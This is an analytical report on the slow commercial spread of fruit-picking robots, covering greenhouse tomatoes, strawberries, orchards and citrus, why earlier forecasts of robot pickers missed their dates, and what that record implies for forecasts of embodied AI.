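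Better evidence would be the cost per bin over a full season, including downtime, staff, damage and the fruit left for people to pick. Growers who paid that cost and signed up again the next year would be more convincing than growers who praised a trial. If CNH or another owner brought the same design to market after two more harvests and a few million dollars, that would prove Cleveringa right. On what is known so far, the robots' poor economics explain Abundant's failure better than a shortage of capital does. advanced.farm probably needed both more money and a much better machine, and waiting for that improvement was expensive because there was only one harvest a year.

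### Sharing the cost of the wait

Western Growers argues in *Forging New Paths* (2026) that venture capital suits these crops badly, because investors want products that spread quickly across large markets, while each crop needs its own machine and has a short harvest. The association now wants growers to pay for development themselves, starting with an iceberg lettuce harvester. Growers who put up money early would help set the requirements, get the best price and have exclusive use for two or three years, after which the designs would be open to everyone. In early 2026 the project had a first draft of its requirements but had not settled whether the funding model would work, according to FreshPlaza's *U.S. harvest automation challenges intensify for specialty crop growers*.

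Washington's apple growers already fund research through Hanrahan's commission, on a much smaller scale. Its new grants for 2026 include about $566,000 for three harvesting projects, roughly 1% of the minimum that Western Growers thinks a typical start-up needs. One of the projects is the simplified robot. Another, at the University of California, Davis, will test multi-camera vision in a simulated orchard before moving to real ones, so some of the work can continue through the winter.

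More than half of the money, $300,000, goes to a mechanical harvester that two people operate. According to the project description, fully autonomous harvesters are often too slow and expensive to compete with people, and this machine is a nearer-term alternative. It bruises 20% of the apples, and the researchers hope to halve that.

Shared test farms make each test cheaper. Reservoir gives more than 30 start-ups access to farmland in California and Arizona by subscription, with a free tier. It plans to open a site in Yakima, Washington, in spring 2027. Its backers include John Deere and Western Growers. A start-up that uses the farm doesn't have to find its own land and tractors or persuade a grower to risk a crop.

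Reservoir's Arizona site also gives vegetable robots more time in the field. Growing Produce's *Reservoir Farms Expanding Its Ag Tech Footprint Into Arizona* explains that companies can work in Salinas, California, in summer and then follow the lettuce harvest to Yuma for the winter. The apple harvest doesn't move south for the winter, so the Yakima farm can't add a second one. *Reservoir Farms to bring agtech incubator to Washington state in 2027* (Daily, 2026) quotes a press release in which Naidu Rayapati of Washington State University said that growers could get useful results within one season, with rigorous validation over several. A robot that starts testing in Yakima in 2027 and needs five harvests would finish in 2031.

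Growers who are reluctant to buy robots could instead pay for picking as a service. Abundant planned to own, transport, maintain and operate its robots, and to charge farms under contract. Growers would avoid a $300,000 purchase, and the company's mechanics would handle breakdowns. But the company has to finance the fleet and cover its cost through the idle months, which is hard for a start-up already short of money. Growers also still need a reserve crew unless the contract covers the fruit lost when a robot fails.

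## Where robots pick fruit commercially in 2026

Most growers who pay for robotic picking in 2026 raise tomatoes in greenhouses or strawberries in gutters. The known fleets are small, and nearly all the figures come from the robots' makers or their suppliers.

| Crop | Company and place | Machines | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vine tomatoes | Eternal.ag, Netherlands | 1 since September 2025, 3 planned for summer 2026 | Early commercial deployment |
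| Snack tomatoes | Four Growers, Netherlands | 5 at one grower | Commercial deployment |
| Snack tomatoes | inaho, Netherlands and Belgium | Not published | Paid pilot |
| Cherry tomatoes | Tokuiten, Japan | 4 planned at one outside grower | Routine use on its own farm, trials elsewhere |
| Strawberries in gutters | Dogtooth, Britain | 70 in 2022 | Commercial deployment on parts of farms |
| Field strawberries | Harvest CROO, DailyRobotics | Not published | Mostly trials |
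| Apples and stone fruit | Tevel, Chile, Italy and California | Not published | Paid pilot, perhaps further |
| Citrus | Nanovel, Spain, Israel and Italy | Not published | Trial, with pilots planned |
| Grapes | Unnamed Chinese machine | Not published | Unclear |
| Kiwifruit | None known | | Trials |

### Greenhouse tomatoes

The German start-up Eternal.ag has had a robot at Van Noord Growers, an 8.5-hectare tomato and cucumber business in the Netherlands, since September 2025. The company's June 2026 press release, published by Perishable News as *Eternal.ag Scales Fully-Autonomous Harvesting Robots With First Customer Van Noord Growers* (2026), announced a long-term agreement and plans for two more robots that summer. Eternal.ag says it designed the robot to work up to 22 hours a day, but the release doesn't include the hours it has worked or the weight it has picked.

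Jeffry Van Noord, a co-owner, expects labour to become so scarce within 10 to 15 years that his business will have to automate most of its work. He doesn't comment on the robot's speed or cost. That he decided to expand after using the robot for more than half a year is better evidence of its usefulness than his forecast, though people still pick alongside it.

The robot harvests up to 85% of the trusses (whole clusters, sold on the vine) and people pick the rest, Eternal.ag's Roel Janssen said in The Packer's article *Precision Over Pressure*. It skips a truss if leaves or stems block a safe path to the stalk. Janssen expects to have a solution for the remaining 15% on the market in 2027.

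Two of the usual difficulties hardly arise with this crop. The plants grow so evenly that the lowest truss ripens on a weekly schedule, so the robot doesn't have to judge colour. It grips and cuts the stalk without touching the fruit, so bruising is much less likely.

Four Growers, a Pittsburgh company, makes a robot that sucks single tomatoes off the vine through a hose. Five of these robots harvest daily at one of the largest Dutch greenhouse businesses, according to Beckhoff's *Farm to Fleet* (2026). That business is presumably Westburg, where several of the company's robots were picking snack tomatoes, according to HortiDaily's *First fleet of tomato-harvesting robots operating in Dutch greenhouse*. FANUC America's *Automating Agriculture* says the Westburg robots were running within a week and harvest around the clock. Beckhoff and FANUC supply parts for the robot, so they have a reason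 to praise it, and neither reports how many tonnes have been picked.

Beckhoff reports a best speed in testing of 2.79 seconds per tomato, or about 1,290 an hour. HortiDaily's *Automation can make local cultivation more attractive* gives a much faster speed of one tomato per second. The two figures may come from different varieties or ways of timing. Beckhoff calls its figure a peak, so the average in a working greenhouse is presumably slower.

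The Japanese company inaho is at an earlier stage. Since November 2023, it has had an agreement with a Dutch grower to be paid for what the company's robot picks, according to inaho (2024). But the company calls its 2026 programme "small-scale" and "pre-commercial" in HortiDaily's *First Belgian grower starts working with snack tomato harvest robot*. In *The Harvesting Robot*, the greenhouse supplier Ridder advertises a vine-tomato robot that it says can cut harvest labour by up to 80%, but that figure is a maximum and could reflect a single good week.

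Tokuiten, a tomato grower in Aichi, Japan, built a suction robot to pick its own cherry tomatoes. In May 2026 it announced that its farm staff now run the robot as part of their normal work. Although this use is described as daily, the robot works two nights a week and picks 31 kg each night, according to Washinmura's *Tokuiten Launches Daily Operations for Cherry Tomato Harvesting Robot* (2026).

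In a typical five-hour run, a robot from the Japanese tomato grower Tokuiten collects about half of what one person picks, the company told Robotics & Automation News in *Japanese tomato grower takes harvesting robots into commercial greenhouse trials* (2026). Tokuiten began a trial at Inochio Farm Tahara in November 2026, with four robots planned for a 0.4-hectare greenhouse. Another trial, at Hibikinada Saien, should run into 2027. These trials will be more informative than the work on Tokuiten's own farm, because the outside growers use other varieties and growing methods and can decide not to use the robot.

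One of the few published measurements comes from *Development of a Tomato Harvesting Robot* (Kuga, Yokoue and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a robot from the Japanese machinery maker Yanmar succeeded with 45% of tomatoes in a commercial greenhouse. That is lower than Eternal.ag's 85%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the robots and the way the tomatoes grow are different.

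### Strawberries in gutters and in fields

In 2023 Tortuga AgTech had about 130 strawberry robots and 20 grape robots under commercial contract, with customers in California and Britain. Tortuga is now part of Oishii, and neither company appears to have published a newer figure. Dogtooth, of Cambridge, England, makes the best-documented strawberry robots still at work. It had 70 robots picking commercially in December 2022, according to Ingenia's *Fruit-picking robots*. Its chief executive, Duncan Robertson, predicted then that the next generation would match the cost of human pickers, with first deliveries in 2024 or 2025.

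The deliveries seem to have come roughly on time. The Independent's *Dyson's vision after vacuum cleaners* describes fifth-generation robots at 10 customer sites. About 20 Dogtooth robots work at Dyson Farming, which grows strawberries under glass in Lincolnshire. In July 2026 Dogtooth announced that it had raised more than £14 million and that trials at Dyson had increased the picking rate from one or two berries a minute to more than seven (Lagonsin 2026, *Dogtooth raises GBP £14 million for fruit-harvesting robots*).

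The best account from a grower is by Marion Regan, who runs Hugh Lowe Farms in Kent. In HortiDaily's *This kind of technology has been a long time coming*, she says that Dogtooth's robots can compete on cost and are about as fast as the slower human pickers. The robots work up to 16 hours a day, including at night. The farm had used them for two years on a block of just over a hectare. It grows about 5,000 tonnes of strawberries, which would take about 230 hectares at the average British yield, so the robots' block accounted for under 1% of the crop.

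Regan's comparison seems generous if it refers to hourly speed. At seven berries a minute, and assuming 20 g per berry, the robot picks about 8.4 kg an hour, while Ingenia gives 15 to 30 kg for a person. The robot can make up the difference by working longer, since it would pick 134 kg in 16 hours and a slow picker would collect 120 kg in eight.

It is harder to tell whether Robertson was right about cost. Dogtooth charges growers by the kilo and aims to match the cost of hand picking, but it may be spending more than it earns on each kilo, with investors covering the difference.

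Gutters and a willing grower aren't always enough for robots to pick fruit commercially. In 2025 Wilkin & Sons, a jam maker with a farm at Tiptree in Essex, was testing a picker smaller than the 2024 prototype, according to the University of Essex's *Trials begin on next generation of strawberry-picking robots* (2025). By October 2026 robots were treating the farm's strawberries with ultraviolet light to control disease. Dorn (2026) reports in *Why Agricultural Robots Struggle to Pick Strawberries* that picking robots still struggled to match people at judging ripeness and harvesting quickly without damage.

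Deployment is further behind in open fields, where the strawberries lie among leaves. AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race* lists eight companies across both growing methods and describes most as still in trials. DailyRobotics, founded in 2023, says its robot picks two to three times faster than people and planned to launch in 2026. Harvest CROO says its robot matches human speed. Neither company appears to have published how many robots it has in use or how many tons they pick in a season.

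### Orchards, citrus groves and vineyards

Tevel, the Israeli company with the tethered drones, has the best claim to commercial work in orchards. The trade magazine Fruitnet reports that Tevel supplies Unifrutti in Chile and HMC Farms in California, and that it raised $18 million in its latest funding round. Tevel lists a third grower, Rivoira in Italy. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Tevel Aerobotics Technologies Ltd* reports that the company has 70 employees and is at the "initial revenues" stage.

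None of this shows how much fruit the drones pick, since a named customer might be paying for only a few weeks' picking each year. In 2023 Tevel worked in Chile with eight drones on one platform (Fruit Growers News, 2023). Its European manager, Simone Pollano, described that work as fine-tuning before the commercial stage. The goal was for each drone to do the work of one person (FreshPlaza's *A flying autonomous harvester robot would be as productive as eight workers*). No grower seems to have published a figure showing whether Tevel reached that goal.

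Washington, the largest apple-growing state in the US, appears to have had no commercial robotic harvest since advanced.farm closed. AG Information Network of the West's *Agridynamics Robotics Apple Picker* suggests that AgriDynamics' machine "could soon be available", but it is still a prototype.

The Israeli company Nanovel is developing a robot that cuts the stems of fresh-market oranges and lemons. Its project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, puts the machine at level 6 of 9 on the EU's readiness scale, which means engineers have demonstrated it in realistic conditions. Pilots with growers in Spain, Israel and Italy are meant to take it to level 8, a complete and qualified system. Nanovel projects 200 robots working by 2030.

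The summary gives a removal rate of 90 to 95% and a cost of €25.10 per bin, compared with €37.20 by hand. These figures are best read as projections, since the pilots had not yet taken place. The robot would fill 1.26 bins an hour, for 16 hours a day, over a season of more than nine months. At that pace, it would fill about 5,400 bins in 270 days and save the grower €66,000. In a 90-day season it would save at most €22,000, and probably less, because the robot's price would be spread over fewer bins.

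The boldest speed claim comes from China's state news agency, Xinhua, whose *Meet China's AI fruit picker and robot farm dog* (2026) describes a grape-picking robot with under 5% damage and up to ten times human efficiency. The article doesn't name the maker or a customer, or explain how efficiency was measured. The claim is hard to believe because robots picking other crops are at best about as fast as a person. No fleet or output figures appear to be available for Chinese apple-picking robots.

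### How much of a crop do robots pick?

Nobody seems to publish the share of any fruit crop that robots pick. British strawberries are the best case for an estimate, because Dogtooth has released some figures and the government counts the crop. British growers produced 99,000 tonnes in 2024, not including glasshouses, according to *Horticulture statistics 2024* (2025). The robots' share is

robots × kilograms per robot per day × days of picking ÷ 99,000,000 kg

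The Independent reports that Dogtooth's robots pick 200 kg a day across 10 customer locations, but it is unclear whether this means 200 kg per robot or 200 kg in total. The table covers both readings, along with estimates based on berries per minute. Every row is based on 20 g per berry and 150 days of picking, roughly the season from the end of May to the end of October.

| Assumption | Tonnes a year | Share of the crop |
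|---|---|---|
| 200 kg a day in total | 30 | 0.03% |
| 70 robots, 1.5 berries a minute for 8 hours a day | 151 | 0.15% |
| 70 robots, 7 berries a minute for 16 hours a day | 1,411 | 1.4% |
| 70 robots, 200 kg a day each | 2,100 | 2.1% |
| 200 robots, 200 kg a day each | 6,000 | 6.1% |

The true share is probably below 1%. The higher rows assume that every robot works at full speed on every day of the season and that none is abroad or in a greenhouse. The last row adds Tortuga's 130 strawberry robots to Dogtooth's 70, even though Tortuga also had customers in California, so 6% is a reasonable upper bound.

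Dyson's figures also suggest that the robots don't average 200 kg each a day. The farm grows 1,250 tonnes of strawberries a year, according to Fruitnet. Twenty robots each picking 200 kg every day of the year would collect 1,460 tonnes, more than the whole crop. The Independent reports only that the robots have picked "millions of strawberries" since 2021. If that meant five million berries at 20 g each, they would weigh 100 tonnes.

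The known fleets cover a smaller share of Dutch tomatoes. Wageningen University & Research's *Yield prediction in vine tomatoes* (2022) puts the Dutch growing area at just under 1,900 hectares in 2022. inaho estimates four robots per hectare, according to HortiDaily's *Limited trial slots still available for harvest robot for snack tomatoes*. At that density, Eternal.ag's planned three robots and Four Growers' five would cover two hectares, or 0.1%. Counting the whole Van Noord site as harvested by Eternal.ag's robots raises this to about 0.5%. Other makers may have unannounced robots, but covering 1% would take about 76 robots in total.

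### Do the robots work where the explanations predict?

If the earlier explanations for the delays are right, robots should have arrived first where plants are uniform, fruit hangs in the open, the season is long and labour is expensive. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Crop | Uniform plants | Exposed fruit | Long season | Expensive or scarce labour | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
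| Dutch greenhouse tomatoes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Commercial |
| British strawberries in gutters | Mostly | Mostly | Five months, longer under glass | Yes | Commercial on parts of farms |
| Japanese greenhouse tomatoes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Own farm, trials |
| Greenhouse sweet peppers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Trials |
| Californian field strawberries | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly trials |
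| Washington apples on trellises | Mostly | Partly | No | Yes | Trials |
| Mediterranean citrus | No | No | Yes | Partly | Trials |
| Chilean apples | Partly | Partly | No | Less so | Paid pilot, perhaps further |

The two crops where robots are most clearly in commercial use, Dutch tomatoes and British gutter strawberries, meet all or most of the conditions. Strawberries allow an especially useful comparison because the fruit is equally soft in a gutter and in a field. Robots have got further in gutters, where the berries hang clear of the leaves, although the two settings also differ in climate and in the companies involved.

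Peppers and citrus show that a long season isn't enough if the fruit is hidden. Washington apple growers have trellised orchards and pay high wages, but their harvest lasts only about three months, which suggests that a short season can also hold robots back. A robot that worked 16 hours a day for 150 days would log 2,400 hours, compared with 900 in the apple model of Charlton and colleagues. Those extra hours help explain how a robot no faster than a slow human picker can find paying customers.

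Several commercial robots avoid much of the problem of detaching fruit unharmed, which also supports the idea that it is a major obstacle. Eternal.ag's and Dogtooth's robots grip the stalk, and Four Growers' robot picks small tomatoes that can survive suction.

The Norwegian company Saga Robotics runs robots that drive along strawberry rows at night and treat the plants with ultraviolet light. They covered 20% of Britain's gutter-grown strawberries in 2025, according to Fruitnet. That is many times the share that robots plausibly pick. Saga's robots face the same mud, cautious growers and short season as picking robots, but they don't have to find or touch a berry. So those shared difficulties can't by themselves explain why picking robots are rare.

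Tevel's work in Chile fits the pattern least well, because its drones pick in open orchards with a short harvest, in a country where labour is cheaper than in Britain or the Netherlands. But it may be less of an exception than it seems, because Tevel has moved its machines between hemispheres to get a longer season, and without tonnage figures we can't rule out that the Chilean work is still a pilot.

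Japan is a different kind of exception, because good conditions evidently don't make up for a slow or unreliable machine. Its greenhouses meet the conditions about as well as Dutch ones, and its farm workers are scarce and average almost 68 years old. But Tokuiten's robot picks half as much as a person, and Yanmar's misses more than half the tomatoes.

High wages are also a weaker predictor of robot use than they seem, because a grower can move production abroad instead of buying a robot. HortiDaily reports that Dutch companies have been shifting snack tomatoes to Morocco and Tunisia, and Canadian production has been moving to Mexico. Some of Britain's larger berry producers have developed farms in Senegal, Spain and Portugal, according to Ingenia.

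Greenhouses usually offer all the favourable conditions at once, so a few deployments can't show which condition matters most. Citrus would be a better test. If Nanovel's robots were routinely picking citrus from dense, unmodified trees by 2030, a long season would have mattered more than exposed fruit.

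## The reasoning errors behind the forecasts

Nanovel's projection for 2030 has a precedent from 2007, when California's Citrus Research Board was backing Vision Robotics and expected robots in the groves by the 2010 or 2011 crop. *Research Funded for Citrus-Harvesting Robot* (Cooper, 2024) reports that the same board agreed to pay Nanovel $900,000, with field trials to start in spring 2025 and delivery of a robot to follow.

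It is only fair to judge a forecast by what the forecaster could have known at the time. Most forecasters published little more than a date, but the board's president, Ted Batkin, also gave his reasons.

### Twenty steps to an orange picker

Batkin counted about 20 steps in the project. It had reached step seven or eight after almost four years, according to The Produce News. The table compares his schedule with the one implied by the project's pace.

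| Assumption | Months per step | Years still needed | Harvester ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's schedule | 2–3 | 2.5–3 | 2010 |
| Same pace as before | 6–7 | 6–7 | 2013 or 2014 |
| Same pace, leaving out the year spent on cost analysis | 4.5–5 | 4.5–5.6 | 2012 or 2013 |

To meet Batkin's schedule, the team had to work two to three times as fast as before. Batkin expected this speedup because most of the remaining steps were "mechanical engineering", which he treated as routine. But in 1982 Wilhelm had scored gentle fruit handling and collision avoidance at 1 out of 5, the same as fruit recognition. Those scores were old by 2007, but nobody had since sold a robot that could pick fresh fruit, so there was little reason to think the mechanical work was easy.

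Even assuming a constant pace was too optimistic, because the steps were not equal. The team had done the cheap work first, in simulation, and left the orchard work for later. The backers had spent about $700,000 and expected to need another $5.5 million, partly to build up to 20 harvesters, so the project was 11% complete by spending, not 35 or 40%.

Fruit Growers News (2011) reported that growers of fresh apples, peaches and sweet cherries were still waiting in December 2011 for a machine that could pick fruit without bruising it. Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported that by July 2013 Vision Robotics was developing a lettuce thinner and a pruner for wine grapes. The pruner was also late, as the company's president, Derek Morikawa, had thought it could be in use by 2009.

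### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this mistake the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even after seeing similar projects run late. They blamed what they called an internal approach, in which planners think through the parts of their own project and ignore how long other projects took.

Their example is a building that will be finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high. Batkin had at least 12 steps left. If each had a 90% chance of finishing on time, independently of the rest, the chance that all 12 would do so was

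0.9¹² = 28%

Kahneman and Tversky add that allowing extra time for delays rarely helps enough, because people stay too close to their first estimate. Morikawa allowed at least a year more than Batkin, but that was still far too short.

The remedy is to take the outside view, which means asking how long such projects usually take. Batkin did have one earlier project in mind, because he had bought one of the first mechanical grape harvesters. That machine succeeded, but it knocked off grapes for a winery to crush, so it was a poor guide to a robot that had to pick oranges one by one without marking them.

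People can also be realistic about projects in general but optimistic about their own. Buehler et al. (1994) consider this combination typical of the planning fallacy. Galen Brown fits it well, since in 2000 he was rightly pessimistic about fruit-picking robots but far too hopeful about his own department's machines.

### What other forecasters could have known

**Most of the work comes after the demonstration.** In about 2018, Harvest CROO had a robot that picked just over half of the ripe strawberries, and the company expected widespread use by 2020. Bac, Van Henten and colleagues had already reviewed 50 harvesting robots in *Harvesting Robots for High-value Crops* (2014) and found that none had become a commercial product. The robots' average harvest success was 66%, and performance had not improved in three decades. The crops and measures varied, so the 66% isn't directly comparable with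 Harvest CROO's figure. Still, the review was good evidence that a working robot could be many years from a product.

**A harvester can perform poorly even if each part works fairly well.** In Fruit Growers News' *Industry invests dollars to allay labor fears* (2008), Morikawa judged most parts of a harvester to be in good shape. Mapping the fruit was "not a problem", choosing the picking order was "just math", and a college team had a bruise-free apple gripper "just about worked out". He may have been right about each part, but losses multiply from one step to the next. The robots that Bac and colleagues reviewed located 85% of the fruit and detached 75%, on average. The product is 64%, close to the 66% they achieved overall. If they had located every fruit, the product would have risen only to 75%.

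That review came six years after Morikawa spoke, but he already knew that robots built more than 25 years earlier had picked only about 70% of the fruit. He thought they missed the rest because they saw one fruit at a time, a problem his map would have fixed. The University of Florida also lists obstacles that block the robot's reach and grippers that fail, which a map doesn't fix.

**A robot has to compete with the best alternative, not the average picker.** The Citrus Research Board compared its robot with hand picking at $18 a bin, according to Good Fruit Grower's *Robots look cost effective* (2008). But the 2008 Fruit Growers News article describes platforms with vacuum hoses that growers in Europe were already using. If a platform made orange pickers 30% more productive, as one did in a later apple trial, the labour cost would fall to about $14 a bin. A robot that picked for $15 a bin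 would then be cheaper than picking from ladders, but might not be cheaper than picking from platforms, depending on what the platform cost.

**Arrival dates also depended on trees and money.** In April 2019, Dan Steere of Abundant Robotics predicted that robotic apple harvesting would be the norm within ten years. That required suitable orchards as well as a good robot. According to the University of Florida, engineers had known since at least 1969 that tree shape was critical. Replanting half of the land and waiting for fruit can easily take more than ten years, although many Washington orchards already had trellises.

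Steere's company also needed another round of funding, which it never got. Kyle Cobb of advanced.farm did better in 2024 by saying that meeting his 2027 date would take another $10 million.

**"Commercial" can mean many things.** *Fruit picking robots* (Bogue, 2020) reported that some products were already on the market and many more were due for "commercial release" within two years. By the end of 2022, Abundant had closed and Dogtooth had 70 strawberry robots at work. The forecast was right if a release means that a few growers are paying, but not if it means that many companies have a machine growers can rely on. *Breakthrough in strawberry harvesting* (Fructidor, 2009) had used the word even more loosely, for a robot whose prototype was unfinished. A better forecast would have specified a number of machines, or of growers who would pay for a second season.

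### Who gave the dates

Seven forecasts of new machines, or of farms without seasonal workers, have clearly missed their dates. Five came from people building or funding the machine. Batkin was seeking about $5 million in donations when he gave his date, and Harvest CROO needed customers.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, distinguishes two causes of overly optimistic forecasts. One is optimism bias, an honest mistake, and the other is strategic misrepresentation, in which forecasters deliberately mislead to win approval or funding. Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, argues that poor data alone can't explain the errors, because some forecasts would then be too high and others too low, and the errors would shrink as methods improved. But rail projects cost an average of 45% more than forecast, and cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

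The missed forecasts were also all too early, but that alone can't show whether anyone was misleading investors. Some evidence points to honest optimism. Morikawa's company stood to receive the money Batkin was raising, yet Morikawa gave a later date than Batkin did. The other two missed forecasts came from Wallace Huffman, an economist, and from researchers working for the Department of Labor, none of whom had a machine to sell.

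Flyvbjerg wants forecasters to bear the risk of their own forecasts. Founders of robot companies already bear at least some of it because they can lose their companies, but this did not make Steere cautious. Kahneman and Tversky had noticed that the planning fallacy often persists even when people are penalized for underestimating.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Flyvbjerg's method, reference-class forecasting, turns the outside view into a procedure:

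1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out how the outcomes of those projects were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Kahneman saw the difference this can make when he was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result.

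The method works best with many finished projects. Britain's transport department had enough to calculate that rail planners should add 40% to their cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. Nobody could do the same for fruit-picking robots in 2007, because there were no finished projects from which to measure a typical delay.

The forecast also depends largely on the choice of class. Within a few years of the end of the Bracero programme, machines were harvesting most of the tart cherry and processing tomato crops. A forecaster who used those machines as the class would have expected quick success, while one who used earlier fruit-picking robots would have expected failure. The robots were the better comparison for Vision Robotics, because its machine also had to find each fruit and pick it without damage. But many of them came from university laboratories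 that never meant to sell a product, so their record makes a company's odds look somewhat worse than they were.

Flyvbjerg concedes that a good class is hard to find for an unfamiliar technology. Kahneman and Tversky suggest using the class to correct an expert's estimate instead of replacing it:

corrected estimate = class average + *ρ* × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. The best guess ranges from the class average when *ρ* is 0, meaning the expert's predictions have been worthless, to the expert's own estimate when *ρ* is 1, meaning they have been perfect. The record of dated forecasts for fruit robots up to 2007 would have justified a value close to 0.

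### Laplace's rule

When a class contains no successes at all, Laplace's rule of succession still gives a probability. It begins by treating every possible yearly chance of success, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After *T* years without success, the chance that the next year also fails is (*T* + 1) ÷ (*T* + 2). Multiplying the chances of failure for *n* years in a row gives (*T* + 1) ÷ (*T* + *n* + 1), so the chance of at least one success is

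*n* ÷ (*T* + *n* + 1)

By 2007, engineers had been trying to build a fruit-picking robot for 39 years, counting from 1968, when Schertz and Brown published their paper on mechanising the citrus harvest. The chance that somebody would achieve commercial deployment on fresh fruit by 2011 was therefore

4 ÷ (39 + 4 + 1) = 9%

Starting three years earlier gives 8.5%, so the exact starting year makes little difference. The chance for Vision Robotics alone was lower, since another company could have been first.

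The rule's answer depends on whether one counts in years, months or decades. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects this technical flaw with the formula *n* ÷ (*T* + *n*), which also gives about 9% here.

A more serious fault is that the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. In 1968 it would have given a 91% chance of a working product by 1978, which is far too high. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report on when AI might match people at mental work, avoids this problem by starting from a much lower first-year chance. It lists 11 ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years. A first-year chance of one in 76 fits that median and lowers the 2007 estimate to about 3%. A fruit picker is arguably a more modest goal than those technologies, so 3% may be too low.

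Above all, the rule ignores improvements in technology. It treats 2007 like 1970, although cameras and computers had become far better. Each failure also lowers the estimate, even if the engineers learned from it. One of Davidson's remedies is to count research effort instead of years. The last row of the table applies this idea to Sevilla and Erdil's formula, using an invented amount of effort.

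| Method | Chance of success between 2007 and 2011 |
|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 9.1% |
| Sevilla and Erdil's version | 9.3% |
| First-year chance of one in 76 | 3.4% |
| Four years bring half as much work as all the years before | 33% |

In 2007 there was little sign of such a surge. According to the 2008 article in Fruit Growers News, the US government was doing less of this engineering than in the 1960s and 1970s. Bac and colleagues also found no upward trend in what the robots could do. The objection is stronger after about 2013, when start-ups brought in much more money and neural networks greatly improved fruit detection.

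The first sizeable fleets of strawberry robots were at work by the end of 2022. In 2007, Laplace's rule would have given a 27% chance of this happening by then, and a 50% chance of it happening by 2047. One outcome can't show that 27% was wrong, but anyone who used the rule without allowing for progress would probably have been too pessimistic about the following 15 years. The rule was more useful for checking promises that robots would arrive within three years.

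### In defence of the forecasters

An optimistic date can raise the money that makes progress possible. Growers' associations paid for all of Vision Robotics' work in orchards and vineyards. By July 2008 they had put in more than $1.6 million, and the work had produced a prototype scout. If Batkin had said 2030, they might not have funded any of it. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), some project managers see optimistic estimates as necessary for getting a project started.

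Some optimists also came fairly close. advanced.farm tripled its robot's speed in one winter, and Dogtooth seems to have delivered its new strawberry robots roughly when its chief executive said it would.

Other forecasters were partly unlucky. Charlton and colleagues found that what a grower can pay for a robot depends heavily on wages, and nobody in 2019 could have known Washington's farm wages in 2026. Few people foresaw the collapse in venture capital after 2021. Brown made his forecast in 2000, before anyone had found citrus greening in Florida. WUFT reported in 2012 that the disease had helped cut mechanical harvesting by about 74% within a few seasons.

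Bad luck only partly excuses the missed dates. Even at their peak, machines harvested less than 8% of Florida's orange land, so Brown's forecast would have failed even without the disease. Kahneman and Tversky also warn that experts tend to assume normal conditions and leave out the chance of a shock. Ten-year plans often meet a shock such as a disease or financial slump, and forecasters can allow for that without predicting which one will come.

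Batkin also probably didn't need an optimistic date to raise the money. Even a 5% chance of a working harvester would have been worth the remaining $5.5 million if success saved the industry more than $110 million. Wilhelm had put the labour cost of a single US citrus harvest, in 1979, at over $600 million. A machine that saved a tenth of that each year would have saved more than $110 million in two years. Growers might still have refused, since those who didn't contribute could have bought the robot too, but Batkin could have made an honest case for the project without promising it for 2010.

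## What the record implies for forecasts of embodied AI

Fruit picking is one job, and an unusually hard one, so its record can't stand for robots in general. Some robots have spread quickly. A company founded by the roboticist Rodney Brooks has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, according to his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Humanoids, household robots, warehouse pickers and driverless taxis each face some of the apple-picking robot's difficulties but not others.

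### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at checkers or intelligence tests, but hard or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox for Ag Robotics* quotes the passage and applies it to farms: software should learn to analyse seed performance well before a robot can pick fruit or pull a weed.

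*Moravec's Paradox*, a University of California (UC ANR) note on harvesting berries by machine, quotes Moravec's evolutionary explanation for the paradox. He argues that the human brain holds a billion years' experience of sensing and moving, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People do the older tasks unconsciously, so they underestimate how hard it is to build a machine that does them. Ted Batkin may have underestimated the mechanical steps of his orange picker for this reason in 2007.

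The paradox ranks problems by difficulty but doesn't predict when they will be solved, and parts of it are now out of date. Software can now find almost every apple in plain view. In a November 2026 test, every language model tested could walk a simulated humanoid to its goal, according to Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Handling objects has remained difficult for longer, in orchards and elsewhere.

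### Brooks's dates for hands, homes and taxis

Brooks has published dated predictions since 1 January 2018 and reviews them every year. Most give the earliest year he thinks something could happen. The table lists the most relevant ones from his August 2026 review.

| Event | Brooks's date | His view in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Still open |
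| Expensive robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2030 | In doubt, because nobody has demonstrated one in a laboratory |
| Affordable version of the same robot | No earlier than 2035 | In doubt for the same reason |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Much further away |
| Robot that carries a package from the van to inside the front door | No earlier than 2028 | Further away |
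| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Won't happen in 2027 |

Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers with nobody in the front seats, but according to Brooks, three groups of people support them. Customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. The cars can cross a city but can't close their own doors, which illustrates how much harder handling objects can be than moving around.

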